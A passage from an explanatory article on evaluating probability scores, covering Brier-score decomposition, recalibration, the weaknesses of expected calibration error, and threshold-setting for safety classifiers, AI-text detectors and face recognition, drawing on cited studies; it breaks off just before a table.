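The Brier score can be split into parts that explain this result. *Reliability* measures how far the scores are from the observed frequencies, *resolution* measures how much those frequencies differ between scores, and *uncertainty* depends only on the base rate:

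Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(sₖ − fₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − π)²

uncertainty = π(1 − π)

Here sₖ is the score in row k of the table, fₖ is the share of positives in that row, nₖ is its number of cases, N is the total and π is the base rate. (Despite the name, a lower reliability term is better.)

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives this in two steps. All the cases in a row have the same score, so their average squared gap is the squared distance from the score to the row's frequency, plus the variance of the outcomes within the row. Then, by the law of total variance, the average variance within rows equals the overall variance minus the variance of the rows' frequencies.

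| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Brier score | 0.118 | 0.129 |
| Reliability | 0.000 | 0.038 |
| Resolution | 0.042 | 0.069 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.118 | 0.091 |

B has much better resolution than A, but its poor reliability outweighs that advantage. Its top row, where the score is 0.30 and the observed frequency is 0.79, contributes 0.033 of the 0.038 reliability term. Replacing each score with its observed frequency removes that term, and B then clearly beats A. The recalibrated figures are slightly too favorable because the map was fitted on the same cases, but B still leads with the less flexible Platt map from the previous section, which gives it a Brier score of 0.093.

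According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful if its Brier score is below the uncertainty term, which means its resolution exceeds its reliability. Raw B meets this condition, with a resolution of 0.069 and a reliability of 0.038.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that strictly proper scores in general can be split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, including for outcomes with more than two classes. For log loss, A has a reliability of 0.001 and a resolution of 0.121, while B has a reliability of 0.085 and a resolution of 0.198. Uncertainty is 0.500 for both.

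Researchers in speaker recognition, where a system judges whether two recordings are of the same person, have used a split of this kind since *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection* (Brümmer and du Preez, 2006). Brümmer and du Preez's measure is a log loss that gives equal total weight to same-speaker and different-speaker trials. They interpret it as an expected loss over a range of applications and separate it into discrimination and calibration parts. Ferrer and Ramos recommend the calibration part, which they call *calibration loss*, because it equals the improvement that recalibration would bring.

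Real scores rarely fall on just five levels, so the evaluator has to estimate the frequencies. The older method sorts the scores into bins. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) uses isotonic regression instead, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose the bins.

### Seven models on biological hypotheses

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, separated ranking from scale on a realistic task. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, asks for the probability that a biological hypothesis is true, given up to 16 earlier experimental results. The hypotheses come from three domains:

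- a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells;
- a line of cancer cells depends on a particular gene to grow;
- a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction.

A result not shown to the model determines whether each hypothesis is true. The test set has 2,000 hypotheses per domain, and half of them are true by design. A constant forecast of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25.

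Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the last both with and without written reasoning. They also trained three versions of the Qwen model, called Ibis0, on 96,000 other hypotheses. Two were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − y)² and state their probability in text, one after reasoning and one directly. The third is a classifier trained on log loss that outputs a number.

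Igoe and colleagues computed the recalibrated figures by cross-fitting a Platt map for each model and domain on two halves of the hypotheses. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed variant of ECE that does not use bins. All figures are averages over the three domains.

| Model | AUROC | Brier, raw | Brier, recalibrated | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
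| Qwen3, direct | 0.661 | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.310 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.270 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.260 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.031 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Ibis0, direct | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
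| Constant 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | – | 0.000 | – |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 rank the hypotheses much better than chance, but both have worse overall Brier scores than a constant forecast that ignores the evidence. Their reliability terms (0.083 and 0.079) are larger than their resolution terms (0.043 and 0.050), mainly because the probabilities they state are too low. Opus 5 beat the constant forecast on genetic variants, with a Brier score of 0.202, but did much worse than it on drugs, with 0.338.

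Platt scaling brought the two models' scores to 0.206 and 0.200. It also changed their order relative to one of the trained models. Before recalibration, the reasoning version of Ibis0 was far ahead of Opus 5 (0.207 against 0.277). Afterwards it was slightly behind, so its advantage had come entirely from the scale of its probabilities.

The Ibis0 classifier led Opus 5 by 0.100 before recalibration and by 0.029 afterwards, so roughly 70% of the original gap was due to scale. After recalibration, both models' reliability terms were below 0.002, and nearly all of the remaining gap was in resolution, which was 0.080 for the classifier and 0.051 for Opus 5. The classifier is better at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones, and no monotone map of Opus 5's scores could make up for that difference.

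A second experiment suggests that the improvement in resolution comes from knowledge of the particular domain. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third. This version kept 58% to 86% of the full classifier's improvement in reliability over the untrained Qwen model, but almost none of the improvement in resolution. They note that all three domains have a base rate of 50%, which may be why the scale carried over so well.

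Some test results, including 53% of those on genetic variants, also appeared as evidence in the training data. Excluding these cases changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, far less than the gap.

Telling the models to start from a prior of 0.5 worked less well than Platt scaling. It improved calibration modestly but made the ranking worse.

The table also shows why an evaluator who recalibrates one model should recalibrate all of them. When both are recalibrated, GPT-5.6-Sol has a calibration error of 0.024 and the classifier has 0.021, a difference too small to matter. If only GPT-5.6-Sol were recalibrated, it would look much better than the classifier, whose raw error is 0.066.

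### Why expected calibration error ranks models badly

The constant forecast has the lowest calibration error in both the EDB-Bio table and the invented example. In the invented example, if each distinct score is its own bin, ECE is 0.012 for A, 0.102 for B, and 0 for a constant forecast of 0.20. Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures should therefore play no part in choosing between models.

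Reporting accuracy next to ECE doesn't solve the problem. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) demonstrated this with a deliberately useless method in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They measured a widely used image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images, then used that number as the confidence for every prediction, leaving the predictions themselves unchanged. The table shows the results on 40,000 other images. With many classes, the Brier score sums the squared gaps over all of them.

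| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

The constant is the best of the three methods by accuracy and ECE, but it scores poorly on both log loss and the Brier score. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy and calibration error, but don't dispute their findings.

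Resin found a less artificial case in a 2022 study by Gupta and Ramdas, who compared ways of recalibrating image classifiers. They preferred a method that replaces each class's probability with the observed frequency in its bin, without rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Resin reanalysed their data for seven classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, the method cut the miscalibration term of the Brier score to a seventh, but the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 78% to 48%. A smoothed form of isotonic regression, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, gave the best Brier scores on both sets.

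Sampling noise also inflates ECE more for some models than for others. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models are each tested on the same 500 cases. One spreads its cases evenly over the ten scores 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. The other gives half of the cases 0.01 and half 0.99. By chance alone, the first will have an ECE of about 0.045 and the second about 0.005. The first model looks nine times worse only because it has fewer cases in each bin and its outcomes are less certain.

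Merging bins reduces this noise but hides real errors, because scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low in the same bin. With a single bin for all 1,000 messages, A's ECE would fall from 0.012 to 0.007.

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) raised the same objection about unequal bias in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They also tested a refined version of ECE that gives every bin the same number of cases and ignores very small probabilities, but the ranking of the methods still changed with the number of bins and the cut-off for small probabilities.

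ECE is still useful for deciding whether one model needs recalibrating. Ferrer and Ramos seem to go too far in saying that reporting calibration has no practical role if nobody can change the system. A doctor who can't alter a risk model still benefits from knowing that its risk estimates are about double what they should be, although using that knowledge is already a rough form of recalibration.

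### Safety classifiers that rank well but state poor probabilities

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 classifiers of harmful prompts and responses, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be under each label, "safe" or "unsafe", instead of predicting the label word. The table shows six of the 13.

| Classifier | Precision-recall area | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
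|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.687 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.718 | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.508 |

Qwen3Guard 8B ranks cases best on average of all 13 classifiers but has only the eighth-best ECE. Llama Guard 3 has the second-best ECE but ranks cases much less well. An evaluator choosing between the two would therefore pick Llama Guard 3 by ECE and Qwen3Guard by precision-recall area.

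The precision-recall areas are averages over six datasets, while the other measures include a seventh that contains only harmless prompts, many of which look suspicious. Qwen3Guard did badly on the seventh, with an ECE of 0.235. Even without that dataset, its average ECE would be 0.122, compared with 0.098 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.077 for LLaDA-Guard.

Lek and colleagues scored the probabilities without adjusting them, so their results show what a buyer with no labelled data can expect from each classifier. The results don't show how much of Qwen3Guard's deficit one fitted map would remove, but Qwen3Guard ranks examples well, which suggests that it would gain a lot.

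The choice between two proper rules can matter. Llama Guard 4 has a better Brier score than ShieldGemma 27B, but its log loss is more than three times as high and the worst of the 13, probably because it made a few mistakes with near-certainty. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the evaluator has to choose the rule that suits the use. Log loss is more relevant for a classifier that automatically deletes messages when it is almost certain, while the Brier score is probably more relevant if people review every flagged message.

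### Raw scores or recalibrated ones?

Ashukha and colleagues argue that evaluators should compare models' log-likelihood (log loss with the sign reversed) only after giving each model its best temperature. They call the result the *calibrated log-likelihood*. The temperature a network learns in training can be far from the best one, and they say that comparing models at unsuitable temperatures can produce practically any ranking.

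In their clearest example, an ensemble averaged the predictions of several networks on ImageNet. Also averaging over altered copies of each image worsened the ensemble's log-likelihood at the default temperature but improved it at the best temperature. In the same study, much of the apparent advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks disappeared once each method was scored at its best temperature. Ashukha and colleagues cross-fitted the temperatures on random halves of the test set and averaged the results over five such splits.

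The objection is that many users have no labels with which to fit a temperature, so they act on the raw probabilities. Igoe and colleagues say of their own Platt results that the method needs past outcomes from the same domain, so it can't be used for a new kind of experiment and may fail if the data changes. For users without labels, the relevant Brier score for Opus 5 on these hypotheses is 0.277 rather than 0.200, because they can't recalibrate the model's probabilities.

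Whether to compare raw or recalibrated scores depends on how the probabilities will be used. A team that will collect labelled cases before launch, as most companies with a moderation queue can, should compare recalibrated scores, since it will never use the raw ones. Raw scores should matter to a person who reads a probability off a chatbot, and to an evaluator checking a developer's claim of "calibrated probabilities". Where labels exist only for some other source of data, the fair test is to fit the recalibration maps on that source and score them on the new one.

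For researchers comparing training methods, it is less clear whether to score models before or after recalibration. If a method's benefit disappears once the models are recalibrated by fitting one number, the method has not taught the model to separate the cases any better, but it may still have saved every user from fitting that number. Publishing both scores takes almost no extra work, and the difference between them shows how much each model gains from recalibration.

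Whoever recalibrates also has to decide how flexible the map may be. Model A's Brier score and log loss stay at 0.118 and 0.380 with every map in this table, to three decimals, but B's do not:

| Model B's scores | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.129 | 0.387 |
| Best temperature | 0.121 | 0.371 |
| Platt scaling | 0.093 | 0.308 |
| Observed frequencies | 0.091 | 0.302 |

At its best temperature, B beats A on log loss but still loses on the Brier score, because most of the error in its top row remains. Ashukha and colleagues studied image classifiers with many classes, where temperature scaling is the natural correction. Platt scaling is a better default for yes-or-no scores like B's.

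### The Decision Score

A leaderboard can also include a model's confidence in a single headline score. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, adopted a *Decision Score* for models that choose among given answers and give a probability for their choice. Each answer gets between 0 and 100 points. Right answers get more than 50 and wrong ones get less, with the distance from 50 depending on the model's confidence.

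A scoring rule can reward confidence in right answers and penalize it in wrong ones and still be improper. Suppose a right answer earns 50 + 50p points and a wrong one earns 50 − 50p, where p is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected score is 50 + 50p(2q − 1). This rises with p whenever q is above 0.5, so a model scores highest by claiming 100% confidence in every answer that is more likely right than wrong. If q is 0.6, stating 100% earns 60 points on average, while stating the true 60% earns 56.

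The actual formula is quadratic, like the training reward for stated confidence described earlier:

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is 50 × (1 + q² − (p − q)²), which is highest at p = q. With q at 0.6, an honest 60% earns 68 points and a claim of 100% earns 60. At p = q the value is 50 × (1 + q²), which grows with q, so the model also does best by choosing the answer it believes most likely. The Decision Score is therefore proper for the choice and its confidence together. With three or more options, it takes no account of how the model divides the remaining probability among the answers it didn't choose.

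Artificial Analysis correctly describes the score as the average payoff over all thresholds. Suppose a user acts on an answer when its confidence p exceeds a threshold t, gains 1 − t if the answer is right, loses t if it is wrong, and gets nothing for passing the question to a person. The average payoff for t from 0 to 1 is half of c − (p − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

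Over a whole test, the score equals 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score), with the Brier score calculated on the confidence in the chosen answer. In one of the tests, a model answers 15 questions about each document and passes only if all 15 answers are right. A model called Clef passed 36% of the documents with a Brier score of 0.27, and Celeris-1.1 Decision passed 24% with a Brier score of 0.15, so both get 54.5 points.

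This comparison uses raw scores, which puts Clef at a disadvantage. If Clef had stated a confidence of 0.36 for every document, its Brier score would have been 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23 and its Decision Score 56.5. Its own confidences scored worse than this constant. A buyer with some labelled documents could recalibrate Clef to do at least as well as the constant, and would then have a model that passes 50% more documents than Celeris, although Celeris might also gain from recalibration. A buyer without labels has good reason to treat the two models as tied.

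## Setting a threshold for each model

Many users only need to decide which messages to block or which essays to question, and for that each model needs a threshold. Using the same threshold for every model, such as 0.5, puts models with low scores, like B, at a disadvantage. Evaluators can instead use the same rule to set each model's threshold, even if the resulting numbers differ. They can set the thresholds so that every model has the same false positive rate, so that every model flags the same share of cases, or so that each model's errors do the least harm.

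The table shows these rules applied to the 1,000 messages. The cost rule assumes that missing a harmful message is twice as bad as flagging a harmless one.

| Rule | A: threshold | A: caught | A: false alarms | B: threshold | B: caught | B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of at most 5% | 0.70 | 80 | 40 | 0.30 | 110 | 30 |
| 120 messages flagged | 0.70 | 80 | 40 | 0.30 | 94 | 26 |
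| Lowest cost | 0.40 | 130 | 120 | 0.20 | 155 | 100 |

(B gives 0.30 to 140 messages, so under the limit of 120 it flags a random 120 of them.)

B does better under every rule. The rules can rank models differently when the ROC curves cross, so the evaluator should choose a rule before seeing the results. Like recalibration maps, thresholds need testing on held-out data.

### The same false positive rate

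A 5% limit on the false positive rate allows 40 false alarms among the 800 harmless messages. A reaches the limit exactly at a threshold of 0.70 and catches 40% of the harmful messages. B catches 55% at a threshold of 0.30, with a false positive rate of 3.75%. Lowering B's threshold to 0.20 would raise the rate to 12.5%, so B can't get closer to the limit. The small difference in false positive rates favours A, so it can't explain why B catches more harmful messages.

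Setting this kind of threshold requires only negative cases. The evaluator sorts the harmless messages by score and puts the threshold just above the 41st highest. This helps with detectors of AI-written text, because human writing from before chatbots is plentiful. The threshold also doesn't depend on the base rate, which is useful when nobody knows what share of essays are AI-written.

Face recognition tests have long worked this way. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that an algorithm accepts as the same person. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), from the US standards agency NIST, plotted this rate against the threshold for each algorithm, so a buyer could look up the threshold that gives a chosen rate.

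Face recognition algorithms give scores on very different scales. *Face Recognition*, a talk by Grother (2026) on NIST's tests, lists the scores that several algorithms gave to photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm gave 6803.72 and another gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. An algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which is higher than 0.4118, but this was a failed match because about one in 500 pairs of different people would reach that score. Grother calls the threshold a matter of policy for the system's owner, and compares algorithms by how many true matches they miss when each one's threshold is set to give a false match rate of one in a million.

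Jabarian and Imas (2025) applied the same idea to AI text detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They found that the detectors' outputs follow no consistent scale. They set a "policy cap", such as a false positive rate of 0.5%, and adjusted each detector's threshold to meet it. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram, a commercial product, met a strict cap without losing much of its ability to detect AI text.

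They also report each detector's discrimination slope, here the gap between its mean scores on AI and human text. On text from Claude Opus 4, OriginalityAI's gap was as low as 0.417 in one genre, while GPTZero's never fell below about 0.8. Yet OriginalityAI had the higher AUROC in five of the six genres.

### The same share of cases flagged

A team that can review only 120 messages can set each model's threshold so that the model flags the 120 messages it scores as most suspicious. A's 120 include 80 harmful messages and B's include about 94. Since both models flag the same number, the one that catches more harmful messages also raises fewer false alarms, so the team never has to choose between a model with fewer misses and one with fewer false alarms.

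Flagging a fixed share of messages also requires no labels to set the threshold, only to judge the result. The drawback is that the share stays the same however few messages are harmful. If only 2% of messages were harmful, flagging 12% of all messages would make at least five out of six flags false.

### The lowest expected cost

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FP, a miss costs C_FN, and a message has a chance p of being harmful. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and letting it through costs p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no worse, when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which rearranges to

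p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is twice as bad, the threshold is 1/3. A school that considers a false accusation 99 times as bad as a missed case should act only when the probability is above 0.99.

In this derivation, p is the actual frequency of harmful messages among those with a given score, so the formula works only on calibrated probabilities. With a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 2 for a miss, the threshold is 1/3. On raw scores, A flags its top two rows, and its 120 false alarms and 70 misses give a total penalty of 120 + 140 = 260. B flags nothing, and its 200 misses give a total of 400. After recalibration, B's top two rows have probabilities of 0.79 and 0.39, so B flags both. It then has 100 false alarms and 45 misses, which reduces its total to 190.

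The calibration map doesn't have to be perfect to set a threshold. Platt scaling gave those rows 0.71 and 0.49. Both are also above 1/3, so the cost is 190. Temperature scaling gave them 0.35 and 0.26, so B would flag only the top row, at a cost of 210.

An evaluator with labelled data can also skip recalibration, try every threshold and keep the one with the lowest total cost. For B, this gives a threshold of 0.20 on the raw score. The evaluator has to repeat the search whenever the costs or the base rate change, whereas a good recalibration map works for any pair of costs.

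Some evaluators avoid stating costs by choosing the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates, known as Youden's J. Jabarian and Imas use it to give each detector its best chance. But this choice still implies a ratio of costs. By the average-cost formula used earlier for AUROC, maximising J gives the lowest cost only if C_FP × (1 − π) = C_FN × π, where π is the base rate. Maximising J therefore means counting a miss as (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm. In a school where 5% of essays are AI-written, that is 19 times as bad, though most schools would consider a false alarm worse. Jabarian and Imas also chose these thresholds on the same passages they used for testing, which makes every detector look somewhat better than it is.

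### Twelve text detectors at one false positive rate

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on AI-written text and on about 15,000 human texts from eight domains, such as news, recipes and film reviews. The text generators, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are now out of date, but the results still illustrate how far apart detectors' scales can be. The table shows seven of the 12 detectors. Each had its own threshold in each domain, and the middle column gives its lowest and highest.

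| Detector | Human texts flagged at 0.5 | Thresholds for a 5% false positive rate | AI texts caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.00% | 0.077 to 0.099 | 79.6% |
| GPTZero | 0.00% | 0.031 to 0.125 | 66.5% |
| Originality | 0.25% | 0.047 to 0.938 | 85.0% |
| RADAR | 3.48% | 0.016 to 0.997 | 70.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 23.2% | 0.860 to 0.940 | 73.6% |
| LLMDet | 96.0% | 0.998 to 1.000 | 35.0% |
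| GLTR | 99.3% | 0.726 to 0.863 | 62.6% |

With a threshold of 0.5, GLTR flags nearly all human texts as AI-written, while GPTZero flags none. When each detector's threshold is set so that it falsely flags 5% of human texts, the two detect similar shares of AI texts. LLMDet looks about as bad as GLTR at 0.5, but it detects a much smaller share of AI texts when it also falsely flags 5% of human texts.

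The detectors' ranking also depends on the chosen false positive rate. Originality leads at 5%, but its rate couldn't be set below 0.62%, while Binoculars did particularly well at low rates. A school that tolerates one false accusation in 1,000 should ask for results at 0.1% instead of using the last column.

Separate thresholds for each domain suit a user who knows what kind of text the model will receive. RADAR needed a threshold of 0.022 for news and 0.997 for film reviews, so no single threshold would have kept it near 5% on both.

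### A lead that came from extra false flags

Detectors set to the same target false positive rate can have different false positive rates on new text. In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) set each detector's threshold for a target rate of 0.1% on 3,000 human documents, then tested the detectors on 600 AI-written documents and 7,521 other human ones. Their own detector, NormDetect, combines the Binoculars score with a small trained classifier.

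| Detector | AI texts caught | False flags among 7,521 human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 21 |
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 8 |
| NormDetect, lower threshold | 61.2% | 21 |

Fast-DetectGPT's apparent lead of almost five points came with a false positive rate of 0.28%, nearly three times the target. When Cui and colleagues lowered NormDetect's threshold until it also produced 21 false positives, the lead disappeared. NormDetect then scored slightly higher, but the difference is too small to separate from chance.

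The lower threshold was chosen on the test data, so it is only a diagnostic and should not be deployed. Choosing a threshold this way is a quick check on a surprising lead and needs no new data. NormDetect stayed ahead at thresholds giving false positive rates from 0.05% to 1%, with an 11-point lead at 0.05%.

A difference of even one false flag can affect a comparison between detectors. NormDetect's detection rate was 5.0 points higher than that of Binoculars run on the same cleaned-up text, but NormDetect raised eight false flags and Binoculars raised seven. When both raised the same number, the lead was 4.0 points.

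The program that searches for the threshold can also make models' results differ. Cui and colleagues used a program from the RAID benchmark that starts at the average human score and moves up in steps until a threshold meets the target. Two versions of the Binoculars score ranked the documents identically but got recalls of 49.3% and 50.5%, because the search stopped at different places on the two scales. Sorting the human scores and counting down from the top gives both versions the same result.

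### Combined detectors and products that give a verdict

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They set one threshold for each detector, at the 99th percentile of its scores on human-written abstracts it had not seen in training, for a false positive rate of 1%.

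At that rate, four public detectors missed more than two thirds of every version's rewrites, even when their AUROC was decent. RADAR, for example, had an AUROC of 0.898 on rewrites by Llama 4 Maverick but caught only 17% of them. Binoculars had a slightly higher median AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT over the 23 versions (0.67 against 0.65) but a lower median recall (2.5% against 4.3%).

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors and compared two screens covering all 23 versions. One runs 23 specialised detectors and flags an abstract if any of them does. The other is a single detector trained on rewrites from all the versions. Rewrites from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model released in August 2026, were the hardest to catch.

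| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each set to 1% | 11.9% | 98.6% |
| 23 detectors, set to 1% as a group | 1.1% | 83.6% |
| Single detector | 0.8% | 66.2% |

Each of the 23 detectors had a 1% false positive rate, but together they falsely flagged more than 1% of human abstracts. The total would have been about 21% if the false flags had been independent, so they partly overlapped. To give the group a 1% false positive rate, Nakajima and Mizuno replaced each detector's score with its percentile among that detector's scores on human abstracts. They then took the highest of the 23 percentiles as the group's score and set one threshold on it. The group still beats the single detector at a nearly equal false positive rate, but its lead on Muse-Glimmer is about half as large as it first appeared.

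Percentiles are also a simple way to put different detectors' scores on one scale, and they don't require any AI-written text. Only 1% of human abstracts reach a score at the 99th percentile, whichever detector produced it. A percentile isn't the probability that a text is AI-written, which also depends on how AI-written texts score and how common they are.

Users can't adjust the threshold of a product that reports only a label. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram using its labels at the vendor's setting. It falsely flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts (0.02%), and its miss rate on AI rewrites ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Their single detector missed 34% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, but its false positive rate was around 40 times as high as Pangram's. It had also been trained on rewrites from the same collection. A journal can't determine from these figures which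 of the two is better at separating AI text from human text.

A fair test would move the adjustable detector's threshold until its false positive rate matches Pangram's 0.02%. At that rate, the detector would falsely flag about six of the 30,925 human abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno had available for setting thresholds. They ran their own detectors at much higher false positive rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. Even at 0.02%, the match would be rough, because the 95% interval for Pangram's rate runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%.

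### How many negative cases a low rate needs

A target false positive rate of 0.1% on 3,000 human documents allows three false flags, so the few highest-scoring documents determine the threshold. Another sample of 3,000 would have different top scores. The true false positive rate at such a threshold can easily be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.3%, so Fast-DetectGPT's 0.28% may be partly due to chance.

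The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly its square root, so a false-flag rate estimated from 25 false flags has a standard error of about 20% of its value, and one estimated from 100 has a standard error of about 10%. If a detector makes no false flags, the number of negative cases needed to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target rate is about three divided by that rate.

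| Target rate | Negatives needed if there are no false flags | Negatives for 25 false flags | Negatives for 100 false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25,000 | 100,000 |

Dugan and colleagues had roughly 2,000 human texts in most domains, which is enough for their 5% target. Nakajima and Mizuno used 5,000 abstracts for most of their thresholds, which is adequate for a 1% target. The invented example has 800 harmless messages, so a 1% target allows eight false alarms and a 0.1% target allows none.

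Researchers can test face recognition at much lower false positive rates because every pair of different people is a negative case. Photographs of 2,000 people make about two million pairs, although these are not independent. Text detectors score one text at a time, so pairing texts does not produce more negative cases.

Subgroups need enough negative cases too, because the error rate can be acceptable overall but much higher for some people. Grother reports that an algorithm with a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000 had a rate as high as one in 1,550 among men aged 20 to 35 from the same part of the world.

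For each of eight kinds of text, Cui and colleagues used the number of false flags to calculate an upper limit on the false positive rate, at 95% confidence, and required it to be at most 1%. DeBERTa-v3 caught 82.8% of the AI texts, far more than NormDetect, and made seven false flags, compared with NormDetect's eight. It failed because two false flags among 521 reviews gave an upper limit of 1.20%. NormDetect's worst result was four false flags among 1,000 Reddit posts, practically the same rate, but it passed because the larger sample gave an upper limit of 0.91%. Cui and colleagues are right that NormDetect caught the most AI text among the detectors that passed, but DeBERTa-v3 might also have passed with a few hundred more reviews.

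Dividing the negatives among several thresholds makes the shortage worse. One method in the same comparison, MCP, sets a separate threshold for each range of text lengths and guarantees a limit on the false positive rate in each. For a limit of 0.1%, each range needs at least 999 human texts, because a new human text has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring higher than all n human texts used to set the threshold. Most of the default ranges had fewer, so MCP never flagged anything in them. It worked best with a single range for all lengths.

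### When ties keep a model from the target

A model with few distinct scores may have no threshold that gives a false positive rate near the target. In an extreme case, Dugan and colleagues found that ZeroGPT flagged 29% of the human news articles and 52% of the human recipes in their test, even at a threshold of 1.0. They marked its results with an asterisk but still listed them beside those of detectors that met the 5% target. ZeroGPT caught 65.5% of AI texts, which looks almost equal to GPTZero's 66.5%, but the two detectors had very different false positive rates.

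It's better to look for finer scores before accepting the ties. In one experiment, Nakajima and Mizuno avoided ties caused by rounding by using the difference between a detector's two raw outputs as the score. Each of the 230 detectors then flagged between 1.002% and 1.006% of the human abstracts used to set its threshold.

In Cui and colleagues' comparison, a detector called Luminol-AIDetect originally classified documents by a majority vote of five features. The vote flagged 14.2% of human documents and left no threshold to adjust. Averaging the strength of evidence from the five features instead gave a score whose threshold could be set to meet the 0.1% target.

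If no finer scores exist, the evaluator should use the lowest threshold that stays within the limit and report the rate the model actually reached, as with B's 3.75%. If a model can stay within the limit only by flagging nothing, its recall at that limit is zero. Its result at a higher rate belongs in a separate comparison, with the other models run at that rate too.

Flagging a random part of a tied group makes the rates match exactly. To reach 5%, B would flag its whole top row plus a random one in seven of the messages at 0.20, and would catch about 58% of the harmful messages. This is useful for calculating a fair comparison, but it is a poor way to treat people, because two students with the same score would get different verdicts at random. The evaluator should therefore also report what the model achieves without random flagging.

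## Reusing a threshold on another model, version or dataset

Reusing a threshold saves the work of labelling cases and deciding which errors matter more, but it can change the error rates and the share of cases flagged. The false positive rate depends on the distribution of scores among negative cases, and recall depends on the distribution among positive cases. The share of cases flagged depends on both distributions and on the base rate. A new model, a reworded prompt or a different kind of text can change any of these while the threshold stays at, say, 0.40.

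In the invented example, if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the thresholds with the lowest total penalty were 0.40 for model A and 0.20 for model B. Swapping them raises A's total penalty from 260 to 320. It raises B's from 190 to 400, because B flags nothing at 0.40.

### Another scoring method

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for finding false statements in long answers. Each method splits an answer into sentences or single claims and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. Most check whether the model makes the same statement when it answers again.

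The threshold test used Llama 4 Maverick's answers to two sets of prompts, one asking for biographies and the other for facts about science and geography. Bouchard and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 on half of the statements and tested it on the other half. They then tried thresholds chosen for other methods. The worst results came from the threshold for a method that turns each sentence into questions, has the model answer them several times, and measures how similar the answers are. The table shows the results of applying that threshold to two methods that check whether other answers imply the sentence.

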